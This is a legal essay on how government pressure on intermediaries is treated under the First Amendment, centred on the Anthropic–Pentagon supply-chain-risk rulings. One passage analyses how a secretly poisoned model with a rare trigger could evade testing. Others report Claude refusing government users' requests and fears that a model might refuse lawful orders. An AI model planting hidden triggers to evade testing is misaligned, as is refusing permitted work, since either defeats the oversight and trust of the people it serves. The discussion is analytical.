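*Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart* (Posner, 2015) involved much larger intermediaries. Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to stop the sex ads on Backpage, a classified-ads website. He had already sued Craigslist over similar ads and lost. In June 2015 he wrote to Visa and MasterCard on official stationery, telling them to "cease and desist" from letting customers use their cards to buy ads on Backpage. The letter cited the federal money-laundering statute. Within days both companies had blocked card payments for all ads on the site, including lawful ones.

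Sheriff Dart could not bring federal charges, and Visa swore that it had not felt threatened. But a Visa employee had written to a colleague that Dart's messages "could easily be taken for blackmail". The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for Backpage and held that a threat can violate the First Amendment even if it is empty. Visa and MasterCard had little financial reason to take a legal risk for Backpage, whose entire 2014 revenue of $135 million was about 0.6% of their combined revenue of more than $22 billion. A cloud company that hosts many AI models could have just as little reason to take a legal risk for one small developer.

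### The *Vullo* test

Other courts gave speakers less protection. Lakier describes a split between judges who asked whether an official had tried to suppress speech with threats and judges who also required the threats to be forceful. In a 1984 case, a Pennsylvania borough urged a bank to remove billboards from land the bank hoped to develop. The bank agreed, and its manager testified that it wanted to stay in the council's "good graces". The appeals court found no coercion, partly because the borough could threaten nothing worse than civil proceedings under a zoning ordinance it had not yet written.

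The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, was investigating insurance sold under the name of the National Rifle Association (NRA), some of which broke state law by covering intentional crimes. In February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. According to the NRA, Vullo then told executives of the insurer Lloyd's that her department would be less likely to pursue unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April, she sent guidance letters urging insurers and banks to review their ties with the NRA. In May, Lloyd's announced that it would stop doing business with the NRA.

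All nine justices agreed that the NRA had stated a valid claim. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion, which FindLaw (2024) reproduces, set out the test. The plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of adverse government action, made in order to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. Sotomayor endorsed four questions that lower courts had been using, though none of them is decisive:

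- What power does the official have over the recipient?
- What were the wording and tone of the message?
- Did the recipient take it as a threat?
- Did the official mention adverse consequences?

An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat, so a court can decide a case like *NRA v. Vullo* without settling the philosophical question of which baseline separates threats from offers. It also did not matter in that case that the insurers had broken the law. Vullo could enforce insurance law, but not to punish the NRA's advocacy.

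Missouri Attorney General Andrew Bailey's letters to four companies about how their chatbots ranked presidents would be a harder case. He had enforcement power over the companies and accused them of fraud, which suggests coercion. But he demanded records and explanations, not a different ranking, and nobody outside the companies knows how they interpreted the letters.

### How much did *Vullo* change?

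Lakier argues that *Vullo* categorically bars officials from using threats or promises to get around the First Amendment's limits on their formal powers. On her reading, the threat need not be severe, the target need not give in, and the official need not regulate the target directly. A congressional committee chair could violate the rule by threatening a company with an unwelcome hearing. So could an official who threatened to hold a hostile press conference unless a company dropped a speaker, although simply holding the press conference would be lawful. Lakier would also apply the rule when officials press a company to spread a message, an issue courts have hardly addressed.

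She favors a clear ban mainly because it is easier for judges to apply and for officials to obey. Formal rules are public, but officials apply informal pressure in phone calls and private meetings, and judges would struggle to work out afterwards whether it was strong enough to violate the First Amendment. Under a ban, officials could still call a company reckless or immoral, as long as they did not attach a penalty to a demand.

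Derek Bambauer, another legal scholar, read *Vullo* more narrowly. He thought the Court had decided the case on procedural grounds and failed to provide the framework that commentators wanted. The justices were reviewing only the NRA's complaint, so they had to assume its allegations were true. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined the opinion, wrote separately that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, since ordinary law enforcement is coercive. The plaintiff must also show how the coercion harmed its speech. That was easy to show in *Bantam Books*, because the wholesaler sold the publishers' books, but Lloyd's sold insurance and did not carry the NRA's message. Jackson thought a retaliation claim might suit the NRA's case better.

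Justice Jackson's distinction between censorship and retaliation in *NRA v. Vullo* matters to AI developers. Defence contractors told to drop a developer are in the same position as Lloyd's in that case, because they do not publish the developer's opinions. The developer's claim may therefore fit retaliation better than censorship, and an official can defeat a retaliation claim by proving that she would have done the same thing regardless of the developer's speech.

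Vullo objected that a broad rule would stop regulators from speaking frankly to the companies they supervise. Lakier replies that officials can protect themselves by explaining the legal basis for their advice and making clear that it is only advice, though she accepts that some officials might still say less than they should.

Lakier's reading has good support in the opinion, which treats the target's reaction as evidence, not a requirement. But Sotomayor also stressed Vullo's direct power over the insurers, and did not expressly overrule the older decisions that Lakier criticizes. A lower court could follow *Vullo* and still decide that a vague hint from a minor official was not a threat.

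### Who can sue?

Four weeks after *Vullo*, the U.S. Supreme Court made it much harder for silenced speakers to have their claims heard in court. During the pandemic, federal officials had urged social media companies to remove posts that the officials considered misinformation, and White House spokespeople had raised the possibility of changing antitrust law. Two states and five social media users sued. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a 6–3 majority held that they could not seek an injunction because they lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue. The Court did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

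Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion requires a speaker who wants an injunction to connect several facts:

1. A particular official pressed a particular platform about a particular topic.
2. The platform then restricted the plaintiff's speech on that topic because of the pressure, and not because of its own policies.
3. The same thing is likely to happen to the plaintiff again soon.
4. An order against the officials would probably prevent it.

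Most of the plaintiffs failed at the second step because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had started doing so before most of the officials' messages. Jill Hines, a healthcare activist, came closest, but the pressure had subsided by the time she sued in 2022, and Facebook could keep its policies even if a court ordered the officials to stop.

For AI users, the rule would be even harder to satisfy. Suppose officials quietly persuade a developer to make its model refuse questions about a vaccine's side effects, and a researcher who relies on the model notices the refusals. She would have to find out about the conversation and show that the pressure was continuing. She would also have to show that the developer had not changed the model for its own reasons, which would be difficult because developers often adjust their models. And because she would be suing over lost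 access to the model's answers, she would need a concrete, specific connection to the speaker, which *Murthy* requires of people who sue over lost access to someone else's speech.

Lakier points out that companies threatened directly by officials do not have to show that the pressure changed what they did, but these companies seldom sue. Two rulings from 2025 suggest when others can sue in their place. In June a New York judge, Mary Kay Vyskocil, dismissed for lack of standing a suit by two unions over the government's cancellation of $400 million in funding for Columbia University. She noted that Columbia, which was negotiating with the administration, had not joined the suit. In November Judge Rita Lin, who would later hear Anthropic's case, let faculty groups and unions challenge a similar campaign against the University of California, which had not sued either. Their members had described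 changing their teaching and research out of fear. Lin barred the administration from using funding threats to make the university restrict its staff's and students' speech. Employees of an AI developer that gave in quietly might try the same approach, but they would have to show that the pressure had inhibited their own speech.

Suing over past pressure is difficult too. Lakier notes that Congress lets people claim damages from state officials who violate their rights, but has passed no equivalent law for federal officials. An injunction is often the only remedy, and it is of little use once the pressure has ended. Even state officials have qualified immunity, which protects them unless earlier cases clearly showed that their conduct was illegal. Although the NRA had won 9–0 in the Supreme Court, the federal appeals court in New York granted Vullo this immunity in July 2025, so the NRA could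 not collect damages from her. The appeals court held that in 2018 the law had not clearly forbidden officials to pressure companies that played no part in the NRA's speech.

### Punishing the speaker

A company that officials punish directly usually has standing, but it has to prove their motive. To win a retaliation claim, it must show protected speech, a response that would deter a person of ordinary firmness, and a causal link between the two, as Media Matters had to show against the FTC. Proving the link means showing that the speech was a substantial or motivating reason for the response. The government can then defend itself by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech, a rule that comes from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). Fred Doyle, a teacher, had told a radio station about his school's new dress code and had made obscene gestures at pupils.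 The school board cited both incidents when it declined to rehire him. The Supreme Court held that criticizing an employer should not leave a person safer than staying silent would have, so the board could try to prove that it would have declined to rehire him for the gestures alone.

A developer that rejects a contract term and also publicly criticizes the agency is in a position like Doyle's. The agency will say it dropped the developer solely because of the refusal. The developer needs evidence that the criticism made a difference, such as a penalty well beyond ending the contract or documents in which officials complain about the developer's press coverage. Judge Lin found this kind of evidence persuasive in Anthropic's case.

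Government contractors face an extra hurdle. Keen Umbehr hauled trash for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and regularly criticized its commissioners in the local press over landfill fees, open-meetings violations and waste. In 1991 the commissioners voted 2–1 to end his contract. The county argued that the First Amendment did not protect contractors at all. Umbehr argued for the strict test that applies when the government punishes an ordinary citizen's political speech. The Justice Department supported him, arguing that a county may not end a contract because of the contractor's speech and that the looser balancing test for public employees did not apply.

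In *Board of County Commissioners, Wabaunsee County, Kansas v. Umbehr* (1996), Justice O'Connor's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court borrowed the test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a case about a teacher dismissed for criticizing the school board's spending in a letter to a newspaper. Umbehr had to show that his speech on a matter of public concern had motivated the commissioners to end his contract. The commissioners could still win by proving that they would have ended it anyway, or by showing that the county's interests as a contractor, "deferentially viewed", outweighed the interest in free speech.

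The balance between a contractor's speech rights and the government's interests depends on what the contractor said. If a developer revealed how the Pentagon was using its model in a secret operation, the government's interest would be strong. A chief executive's essay calling for AI regulation would hardly interfere with the work, so the government would have a weak case for ending a contract over it.

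O'Connor limited the Umbehr ruling to existing commercial relationships, leaving open whether a company bidding for its first contract can sue. She also wrote that the county would have needed a much stronger justification to punish Umbehr's speech using its sovereign power over citizens rather than its power over its own contracts, according to FindLaw. By that reasoning, an agency that ends its own contract with a developer should get more deference than one that tells other companies to stop dealing with the developer.

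In a companion case, a city removed a towing company from its list of contractors after the owner refused to support the mayor's re-election campaign. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a government needs some justification beyond disliking a contractor's political association.

### Conditions on benefits

Courts have also decided what the government may demand in return for money it has no duty to give. The leading modern case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress funded groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad on the condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some of the groups worked with sex workers and feared that the pledge would alienate the people they were trying to help. They also feared having to censor discussions at events they paid for themselves.

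Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a 6–2 majority, accepted that Congress could decide what its money paid for, and so could forbid groups to spend grants on promoting prostitution. But he found that the pledge reached outside the funded programme, because an organization cannot hold one belief when it spends the government's money and another when it spends its own. The Court contrasted this with *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which it had let the government bar doctors in a subsidized family-planning programme from counselling patients about abortion. The clinics in that case could still provide the counselling separately. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented in the 2013 case, arguing that the government may prefer partners who share its aims. A defence ministry could make the same argument about a supplier that disapproves of its work.

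The distinction between terms that define what the government is buying and terms that reach beyond the purchase favours the government on many AI contract terms. An "any lawful use" clause that covers only the Pentagon's own use of a model defines what the Pentagon is buying. A demand that the developer drop its usage limits for every customer, or stop lobbying for regulation, would reach well beyond the purchase. The federal requirement for "unbiased" models is harder to classify. It governs what agencies buy, but a company that trains one model for all its customers may change that model for everyone to keep the government's business. The government could answer that the company is free to offer two versions.

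The type of benefit also matters. In *Umbehr*, O'Connor described a range of cases, from government employees, who work closely with the government, to people claiming tax exemptions. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Court struck down a California rule that required veterans to swear a loyalty declaration to get a property-tax exemption. A tariff exemption is also relief from a tax, so officials would find it hard to justify making one depend on a company's opinions.

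In September 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs applied retaliation and unconstitutional-conditions law to the Trump administration's dispute with Harvard University. The administration had demanded changes to Harvard's governance, hiring and admissions, including outside audits of the range of viewpoints on campus. It froze about $2.2 billion in funding within hours of Harvard's public refusal. Government lawyers said the administration was fighting antisemitism, but Burroughs found little connection between that goal and the research grants it had cut. The government appealed.

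### Is a usage policy speech?

Much of the pressure on developers has nothing to do with speech. Similarly, President Kennedy was not trying to silence steel companies when he forced them to cancel a price increase. Officials gave a security reason when they asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June 2026. If such a reason is genuine, the First Amendment offers the company little help, and it has to argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or denied it a fair hearing.

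Developers' limits on military use are contract terms, but they also partly express what a company believes. The closest precedent is *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006). Many law schools had restricted military recruiters because the armed forces excluded openly gay people, and Congress responded by threatening their universities' funding. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, reasoning that it regulated what the schools did, not what they said, and that they could admit recruiters while still criticizing the policy. Government lawyers could argue that a developer can likewise supply a model for all lawful uses and still publicly oppose some of them.

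The comparison is weaker if a model's output is the developer's speech. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites that conflicted with her beliefs. A developer ordered to retrain a model might argue that it, too, is being forced to express something. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), most justices regarded a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, but Justice Barrett asked whether this would still be true if the platform left those choices to an AI.

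In May 2025, in an early ruling against an AI company, Florida judge Anne Conway declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage of the case. A mother had sued the chatbot's maker, Character Technologies, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. Courts may reach different answers for different parts of a model's behaviour. Training a model to avoid taking sides on abortion is something like an editorial decision, while a filter that blocks requests for malicious code is more like a safety feature, and an order to change it looks more like ordinary product regulation.

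A developer that argues publicly for the limits it sets on its AI has a stronger First Amendment claim if officials punish it, because the argument is speech even if the limits are not. A developer that sets the same limits but never discusses them publicly might have no claim.

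## Why did two federal courts reach opposite results on Anthropic?

A developer has a First Amendment claim if officials punish it for arguing in public, but usually not if they stop doing business with it for refusing a contract term. Two federal courts disagreed about which of these had happened to Anthropic. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held 2–1 that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic over the contract.

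The courts reached opposite results partly because Judge Lin was applying a narrower statute. But they also disagreed about why the same officials acted as they did in the same week, and differences in statutory wording cannot explain that disagreement.

### Two lawsuits over one decision

Anthropic had to sue twice because only the D.C. Circuit may review action under section 4713. Judge Lin therefore could not rule on the designation made under that section, and the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing the president's order or Hegseth's order to contractors.

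| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao; Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting |
| What they reviewed | Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's order to contractors, the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
| Did a statute authorize it? | Not the designation or the order to contractors | Yes |
| Did it violate the First Amendment? | Yes | No |
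| Did it violate due process? | Yes | No |

The courts were already diverging in the spring. Judge Lin blocked the three measures before her on 26 March, and on 8 April the Washington judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. The government appealed Judge Lin's order to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but did not ask it to suspend the order during the appeal. The Washington judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, and that its petition raised "novel and difficult questions" about what counts as a supply-chain risk and an urgent need, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they were unwilling to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war. At the argument in May, Katsas and Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg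 Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Most outside briefs backed Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket lists briefs supporting the company from former military secretaries, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Rozenshtein, who had thought the Defense Production Act favoured the government, also filed a brief for Anthropic. The only brief for the Pentagon came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump.

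Anthropic lost one claim before Judge Lin, its argument that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using its technology. She held that a complaint that a president has exceeded a statute is not a constitutional claim, and that Anthropic had mentioned the procurement statutes only in passing. The loss had little effect on Anthropic because she found the same order retaliatory. It could matter more to a developer that refuses the government's terms in private and then faces a presidential ban, because that developer may have no speech to base a retaliation claim on.

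### Can an open refusal be a supply-chain risk?

Emil Michael wrote in his memo for the Pentagon that Anthropic's usage limits gave it an "operational veto", and that this met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Judge Lin disagreed. Section 3252 concerns what "an adversary" might do through sabotage or subversion, and she read it as aimed at covert acts, not at positions a vendor takes openly in negotiations. The Senate report on the law described counterfeit parts and malicious code. She wrote that if a secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found too stubborn to trust, the statute would barely restrain him and the ordinary protections for contractors would mean little.

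Her reading fits section 3252 well. Sabotage depends on the customer not knowing about it, and Anthropic had written its two bans into the contract.

Section 4713 covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, so Katsas did not have to treat Anthropic as an adversary. The D.C. Circuit relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent behavior the company does not want. These restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles, and Amodei has described the result as a model with its own "identity, character, values, and personality". A military buyer could reasonably worry that a model with its developer's values might refuse an order the buyer considers lawful.

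However, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over two contract terms, not the restrictions built into Claude, and the company had no technical means of enforcing those terms. The refusals Judge Lin discussed, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude. They show that Anthropic can shape what a model will do, but they are weak evidence that Claude Gov would have refused a lawful military task.

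Katsas's reading is also very broad. If "manipulate" can mean "control", most software suppliers do it. For example, a company whose program stops working when a licence expires controls how the product operates and could disrupt its user. The law would still require that the exclusion be necessary for national security and that no milder measure be reasonably available, but those limits would constrain the agency little if judges usually defer to it on both. Anthropic later similarly objected that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

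Judge Henderson dissented because she concluded that section 4713 did not authorize the exclusion. She therefore did not need to decide the First Amendment claim, as Reason's *Anthropic’s "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains. (The Clearinghouse's summary has her arguing that Anthropic *did* meet the definition of a supply-chain risk. That would have been a reason to side with the majority, so the summary has probably lost a "not".)

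The text of section 4713 can support either side. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the specific items before it. Here those items are sabotage, malicious tampering and extracting data, which favours a narrow meaning of "manipulate". But Congress left out the word "adversary" and attached "maliciously" to only one item, which favours a broader meaning.

### Could Anthropic interfere with Claude?

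The government's account of the danger changed as the case went on. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were telling Judge Lin that access to deployed models was not the department's "true concern". They still feared that Anthropic might "poison" a future model by secretly training it to misbehave.

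Whether testers would catch this depends on how often the model misbehaves. Suppose a poisoned model refuses one request in a million, and testers try 10,000 typical requests. The chance that they see at least one refusal is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000, or about 1%. If the model refuses one request in a thousand, the chance is above 99.99%. Testing should therefore catch a model that often refuses military work, as a model might if its developer had trained it to share the developer's moral objections, but it could easily miss a rare trigger planted by a saboteur.

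Judge Lin accepted that Anthropic could in theory tamper with a model, but the government had given her no specific reason to believe it would. The government had searched the Anthropic technology it already had and did not report finding any tampering. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new model, so concern about future models did not justify acting before hearing from the company.

At the May argument, Katsas was willing to set aside the fear of a remote shutdown, but said the Pentagon still had the concern that "the model is unpredictable." Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) noted that all AI models are unpredictable. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said that the main issue was trust, and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". This was a better argument than poisoning because it did not assume that anyone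 at Anthropic would commit sabotage. A company that insists on two limits today may openly insist on a third when the next contract comes up. But that is a problem with relying on Anthropic in future, which the Pentagon could solve by using another supplier.

The courts also described one of the central incidents differently. The majority wrote that a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in a continuing overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Judge Lin appears to describe the same episode in discussing the Anthropic executive's remark to a Pentagon software vendor, and she stressed that the company had not tried to stop the operation. Both accounts could be accurate. Amodei's assurance that he did not object to one operation may not settle doubts about the next, though it makes excluding the company immediately harder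 to justify.

### Speech or the contract?

Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion was a serious enough penalty to support a retaliation claim, but he found no causal link between the two. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a $200 million agreement in July 2025. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei published his long essay in January 2026, and acted only after the company refused the "all lawful uses" term. Hegseth's post on X was full of insults, but Katsas thought such rhetoric was seldom a good guide to whether an action was lawful, and that the underlying complaint was about the contract.

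The same timeline creates a problem for Katsas's explanation, because Judge Lin noted that Anthropic's two bans had also applied for two years. If the Pentagon's long tolerance of Anthropic's speech shows that speech was not the cause, its long tolerance of the contract terms might show that they were not the cause either. Katsas's side can answer that the demand for "all lawful uses" dated only from the autumn of 2025, so Anthropic's refusal was new, but its public quarrel with the Pentagon was also new.

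The timing of the penalties doesn't show whether they were a response to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term or to its criticism of what the Pentagon wanted to do. Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both, and the penalties came the next day.

Judge Lin therefore gave weight to other evidence. Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic had chosen to "publicly spat" with the department. Officials also announced the punishment on social media before making any of the required findings, which she thought made little sense unless they wanted to make an example of the company. Hegseth and Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and she took this to mean public pressure because the private emails had been polite.

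Government lawyers had argued that a private refusal would have posed the same risk. Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with their argument that Anthropic might secretly alter, or "poison", a model whatever the contract said. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the risk, and the refusal to sign could not by itself explain the designation. The government might have answered that a company willing to sign is less likely to cheat. The government also cited the continued negotiations as proof that speech was not the problem, but Judge Lin thought it was seeking a quiet deal by email while punishing the company publicly.

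Michael's memo is the best evidence for her conclusion. If he had cared only about the contract term, he would not have needed to mention newspapers. But a customer may have ordinary commercial reasons to distrust a supplier that airs private negotiations, so the memo does not rule out an innocent explanation. The passage of Katsas's opinion reprinted in Reason addresses Hegseth's post but not the memo's complaints about the press.

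The two courts also placed the burden of proof differently. Judge Lin decided that speech had been a substantial motive, then required the government to prove that it would have done the same anyway. Katsas decided that Anthropic had not shown any causal connection, so the government had nothing to prove. The officials' motives were probably mixed, and in such cases a company has a much better chance if the court requires that proof from the government.

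The results also differed because Judge Lin was reviewing broader measures. A government-wide ban and an order telling contractors to shun Anthropic went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to change suppliers. That made it easier to infer punishment, and it was why she declined to use the *Umbehr* balancing test, which gives the government more freedom when it acts as a customer. She added that Anthropic would have won under that test too. The appeals court was reviewing a narrower exclusion, covering the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' work on them, which looks much more like a purchasing decision.

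### What notice did the government owe?

Anthropic had no chance to answer the Pentagon's accusations before either designation took effect, and Judge Lin held that the Constitution entitled it to one. She relied on the D.C. Circuit's own decision, issued nine days earlier, in favour of Hesai, the Chinese lidar maker. The government had publicly labelled Anthropic an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work. Government lawyers denied that the label had done any harm, citing the company's growing revenue in the spring. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been in force for much of that time.

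She also thought advance notice would have made a difference, because the company could easily have corrected Michael's belief that it could disable or change Claude during a war.

Hegseth had used section 4713's urgent procedure, which lets an agency act first and hear the supplier afterwards. Katsas held that the Pentagon had met its obligations by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons, then giving it a fair chance to contest them. In support, the appeals court could point to Anthropic's request for reconsideration, which the Pentagon had decided by 4 June, after the case was argued. Anthropic then filed a second petition, apparently to challenge that decision, and the judges ordered more briefs and decided both petitions together.

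The Pentagon's conduct showed little urgency. Hegseth allowed up to six months for the transition, and Michael was still sending Amodei contract language the day after Hegseth signed the designations. The Pentagon could reply that it was fighting a war and needed to stop installing Claude at once, even if removing it would take months. That is a fair reason to start quickly, but it does not explain why officials could not have given Anthropic the four-page memo and a few days to respond.

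The ruling is also in tension with Hesai's case, in which the same court, in an opinion by a different judge, required specific reasons for withholding notice. One difference is that Congress wrote the urgent procedure into section 4713. But an agency can follow a statute and still violate the Constitution, as Judge Lin pointed out when the government made a similar argument about section 3252.

### Deference and pretext

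Neither court denied that judges should defer to officials on national security, but they disagreed about which questions called for deference. Katsas saw the case as a question of how to balance the risks of a new technology, which he considered the secretary's responsibility. The argument for deference is strong when the question is put that way, because judges have no special knowledge of how much unpredictability a commander can tolerate.

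Most of Judge Lin's findings concerned things she could check without military expertise. The Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment to its under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was also the negotiator. He explained that his office had taken over this work for AI in a reorganization, but the rules had not changed. The record did not identify any milder measures that officials had considered. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees lacked the discussion of alternatives that section 3252 requires. The government called these errors harmless, but Judge Lin disagreed because Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information.

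In the appeals court, Swingle said that the Pentagon needed the designation to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that the Pentagon could simply have stopped doing business with the company. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* also contrasted the designation with an ordinary winding-down of the relationship. The government's best response is that ending its own contracts would not keep Claude out of products that other firms build for it. Judge Lin answered that existing rules restrict subcontracts with debarred firms. But those rules apply only after an agency has started or finished a debarment or similar action, and they exempt commercial off-the-shelf products. The Pentagon would probably have needed to add a new term to its contracts, which would have been slower than a designation but much less damaging to Anthropic.

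Judge Lin also concluded that the Pentagon's stated reasons were a pretext. She compared the case with *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the Trump administration's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. Courts usually let officials prefer an outcome before the staff work begins. In a 2022 immigration case, the Supreme Court accepted a decision that the government had taken six weeks to reconsider. But Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, and Michael finished the memo justifying it the following Monday. Every document supporting the designation was written after the order or for the lawsuit, except a contractor's report dated two days after the ultimatum, which Lin did not think showed any relevant risk.

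This evidence proves that the decision came before the analysis, but it less clearly proves that the reason was false. Hegseth had objected to a vendor having a veto since his first threat on 24 February, and he was probably sincere. The claims about backdoors and remote control came later and did not survive scrutiny, so "pretext" describes them well. The objection to a veto was a lawful reason under Katsas's reading of section 4713 but not under Judge Lin's reading of section 3252.

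Thayer, who had filed the brief for the Pentagon, agreed with Judge Lin that officials should not be able to end judicial review by invoking national security. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, welcomed the later decision for the same reason. This concern justifies changing suppliers, which Judge Lin allowed, but gives much less support to a government-wide ban or a boycott.

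### How much do the statutes explain?

If Katsas and Rao had heard Judge Lin's case, they might well have agreed with her that Anthropic was not "an adversary" under section 3252, since their own ruling relied on broader wording. They would also have had to deal with the missing intelligence assessment, which only the section 3252 rules require. The two decisions are compatible on those points.

If Judge Lin had heard the section 4713 case, she might have accepted the broader definition and still ruled for Anthropic. A statute cannot authorize retaliation for protected speech, and her reasons for finding retaliation did not depend on the word "adversary". The courts' findings on motive contradict each other, because Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same public ultimatum, and it would be strange if only one were retaliation.

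| Point of disagreement | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|
| Whether an open refusal can be a supply-chain risk | The statutes, though Henderson's dissent shows that section 4713 does not dictate the answer |
| Whether Anthropic should have had notice first | The emergency procedure in section 4713, the later reconsideration, and the judges' views of urgency |
| What caused the exclusion | The judges' approach to proof, and the extra measures before Judge Lin |
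| How far to defer | The judges' approach |
| Whether the reasons were a pretext | The judges' approach to the same officials' words, and the statutes' different lists of lawful reasons |

Politics is a poor guide to how the judges voted, though it may have played some part. President Biden appointed Lin and President Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but the first President Bush appointed Henderson, who dissented.

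### What the Pentagon may still do

The rulings overlap less than the headlines suggested. Judge Lin never required the Pentagon to use Claude, and the appeals court never approved the president's ban or the boycott. Taken together, they leave the government in this position:

| Action | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to another AI supplier | Allowed, by lawful means | Allowed | Allowed |
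| Keep Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon | Not under section 3252 | Allowed under section 4713 | Allowed |
| Tell contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic | Forbidden | Not at issue | Forbidden |
| Make every agency drop Anthropic because the president said so | Forbidden | Not at issue | Forbidden |

The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the boycott, but it refused to agree to an injunction, arguing that he could not have meant what he wrote. Judge Lin replied that the Pentagon could enforce such an order quietly by not giving new contracts to firms that ignored it.

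She also held that eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had acted unlawfully when they cut Anthropic off on the president's instructions. Five more, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, won on that claim because they had taken only interim steps. All of these agencies may still choose a different model for reasons of their own. Under the appeals court's ruling, another agency head could also make a separate section 4713 determination against Anthropic, or against a different developer with similar limits, but would need to make a written finding about that agency's own security needs.

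### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, either through the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the case raises questions of exceptional importance, that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with earlier rulings by the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit. It also cited the conflict with Judge Lin's ruling, but that carries less weight than a conflict with the D.C. Circuit's own precedent, because a district court's ruling does not bind any appeals court. The Hesai decision is an obvious candidate for a conflicting precedent.

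A week later, former defense secretary Leon Panetta, former national security officials and Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The request was still pending in late November. If a majority of the active judges grant it, the court would ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment, but the Pentagon's exclusion would stay in force unless the judges also suspended it.

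In California, Judge Lin left the terms of the permanent injunction to a separate order and refused the government's request for a seven-day delay, noting that the government had been complying with her March order for five months without reporting any harm. The government's appeal of the March order had been on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Judge Lin that the officials were retaliating, and the D.C. Circuit stands by its panel, two appeals courts will have reached opposite conclusions about the same officials' motives. The Supreme Court would then have a stronger reason to take the case.

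## What does such pressure do to AI safety commitments?

Both rulings leave the Pentagon free to stop buying from a developer whose usage policy it dislikes, and neither could require the developer to keep that policy. Whether a safety commitment survives pressure therefore depends mostly on how much the developer values it, how much officials can make the developer lose, and whether a rival will sell what the developer won't.

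### What makes a promise last

A promise is more likely to last if breaking it has serious consequences. A developer can change a usage policy by editing a web page, so the consequences have to come from elsewhere, such as employees resigning or customers leaving. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, adds a legal penalty for breaking one kind of promise. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. They can still rewrite the framework if they publish the change and their reasons, and the law does not cover limits on military use.

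A promise is also stronger if somebody would notice a breach. Anthropic's two bans on Pentagon work were weak by that standard. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses its models or read the prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores.

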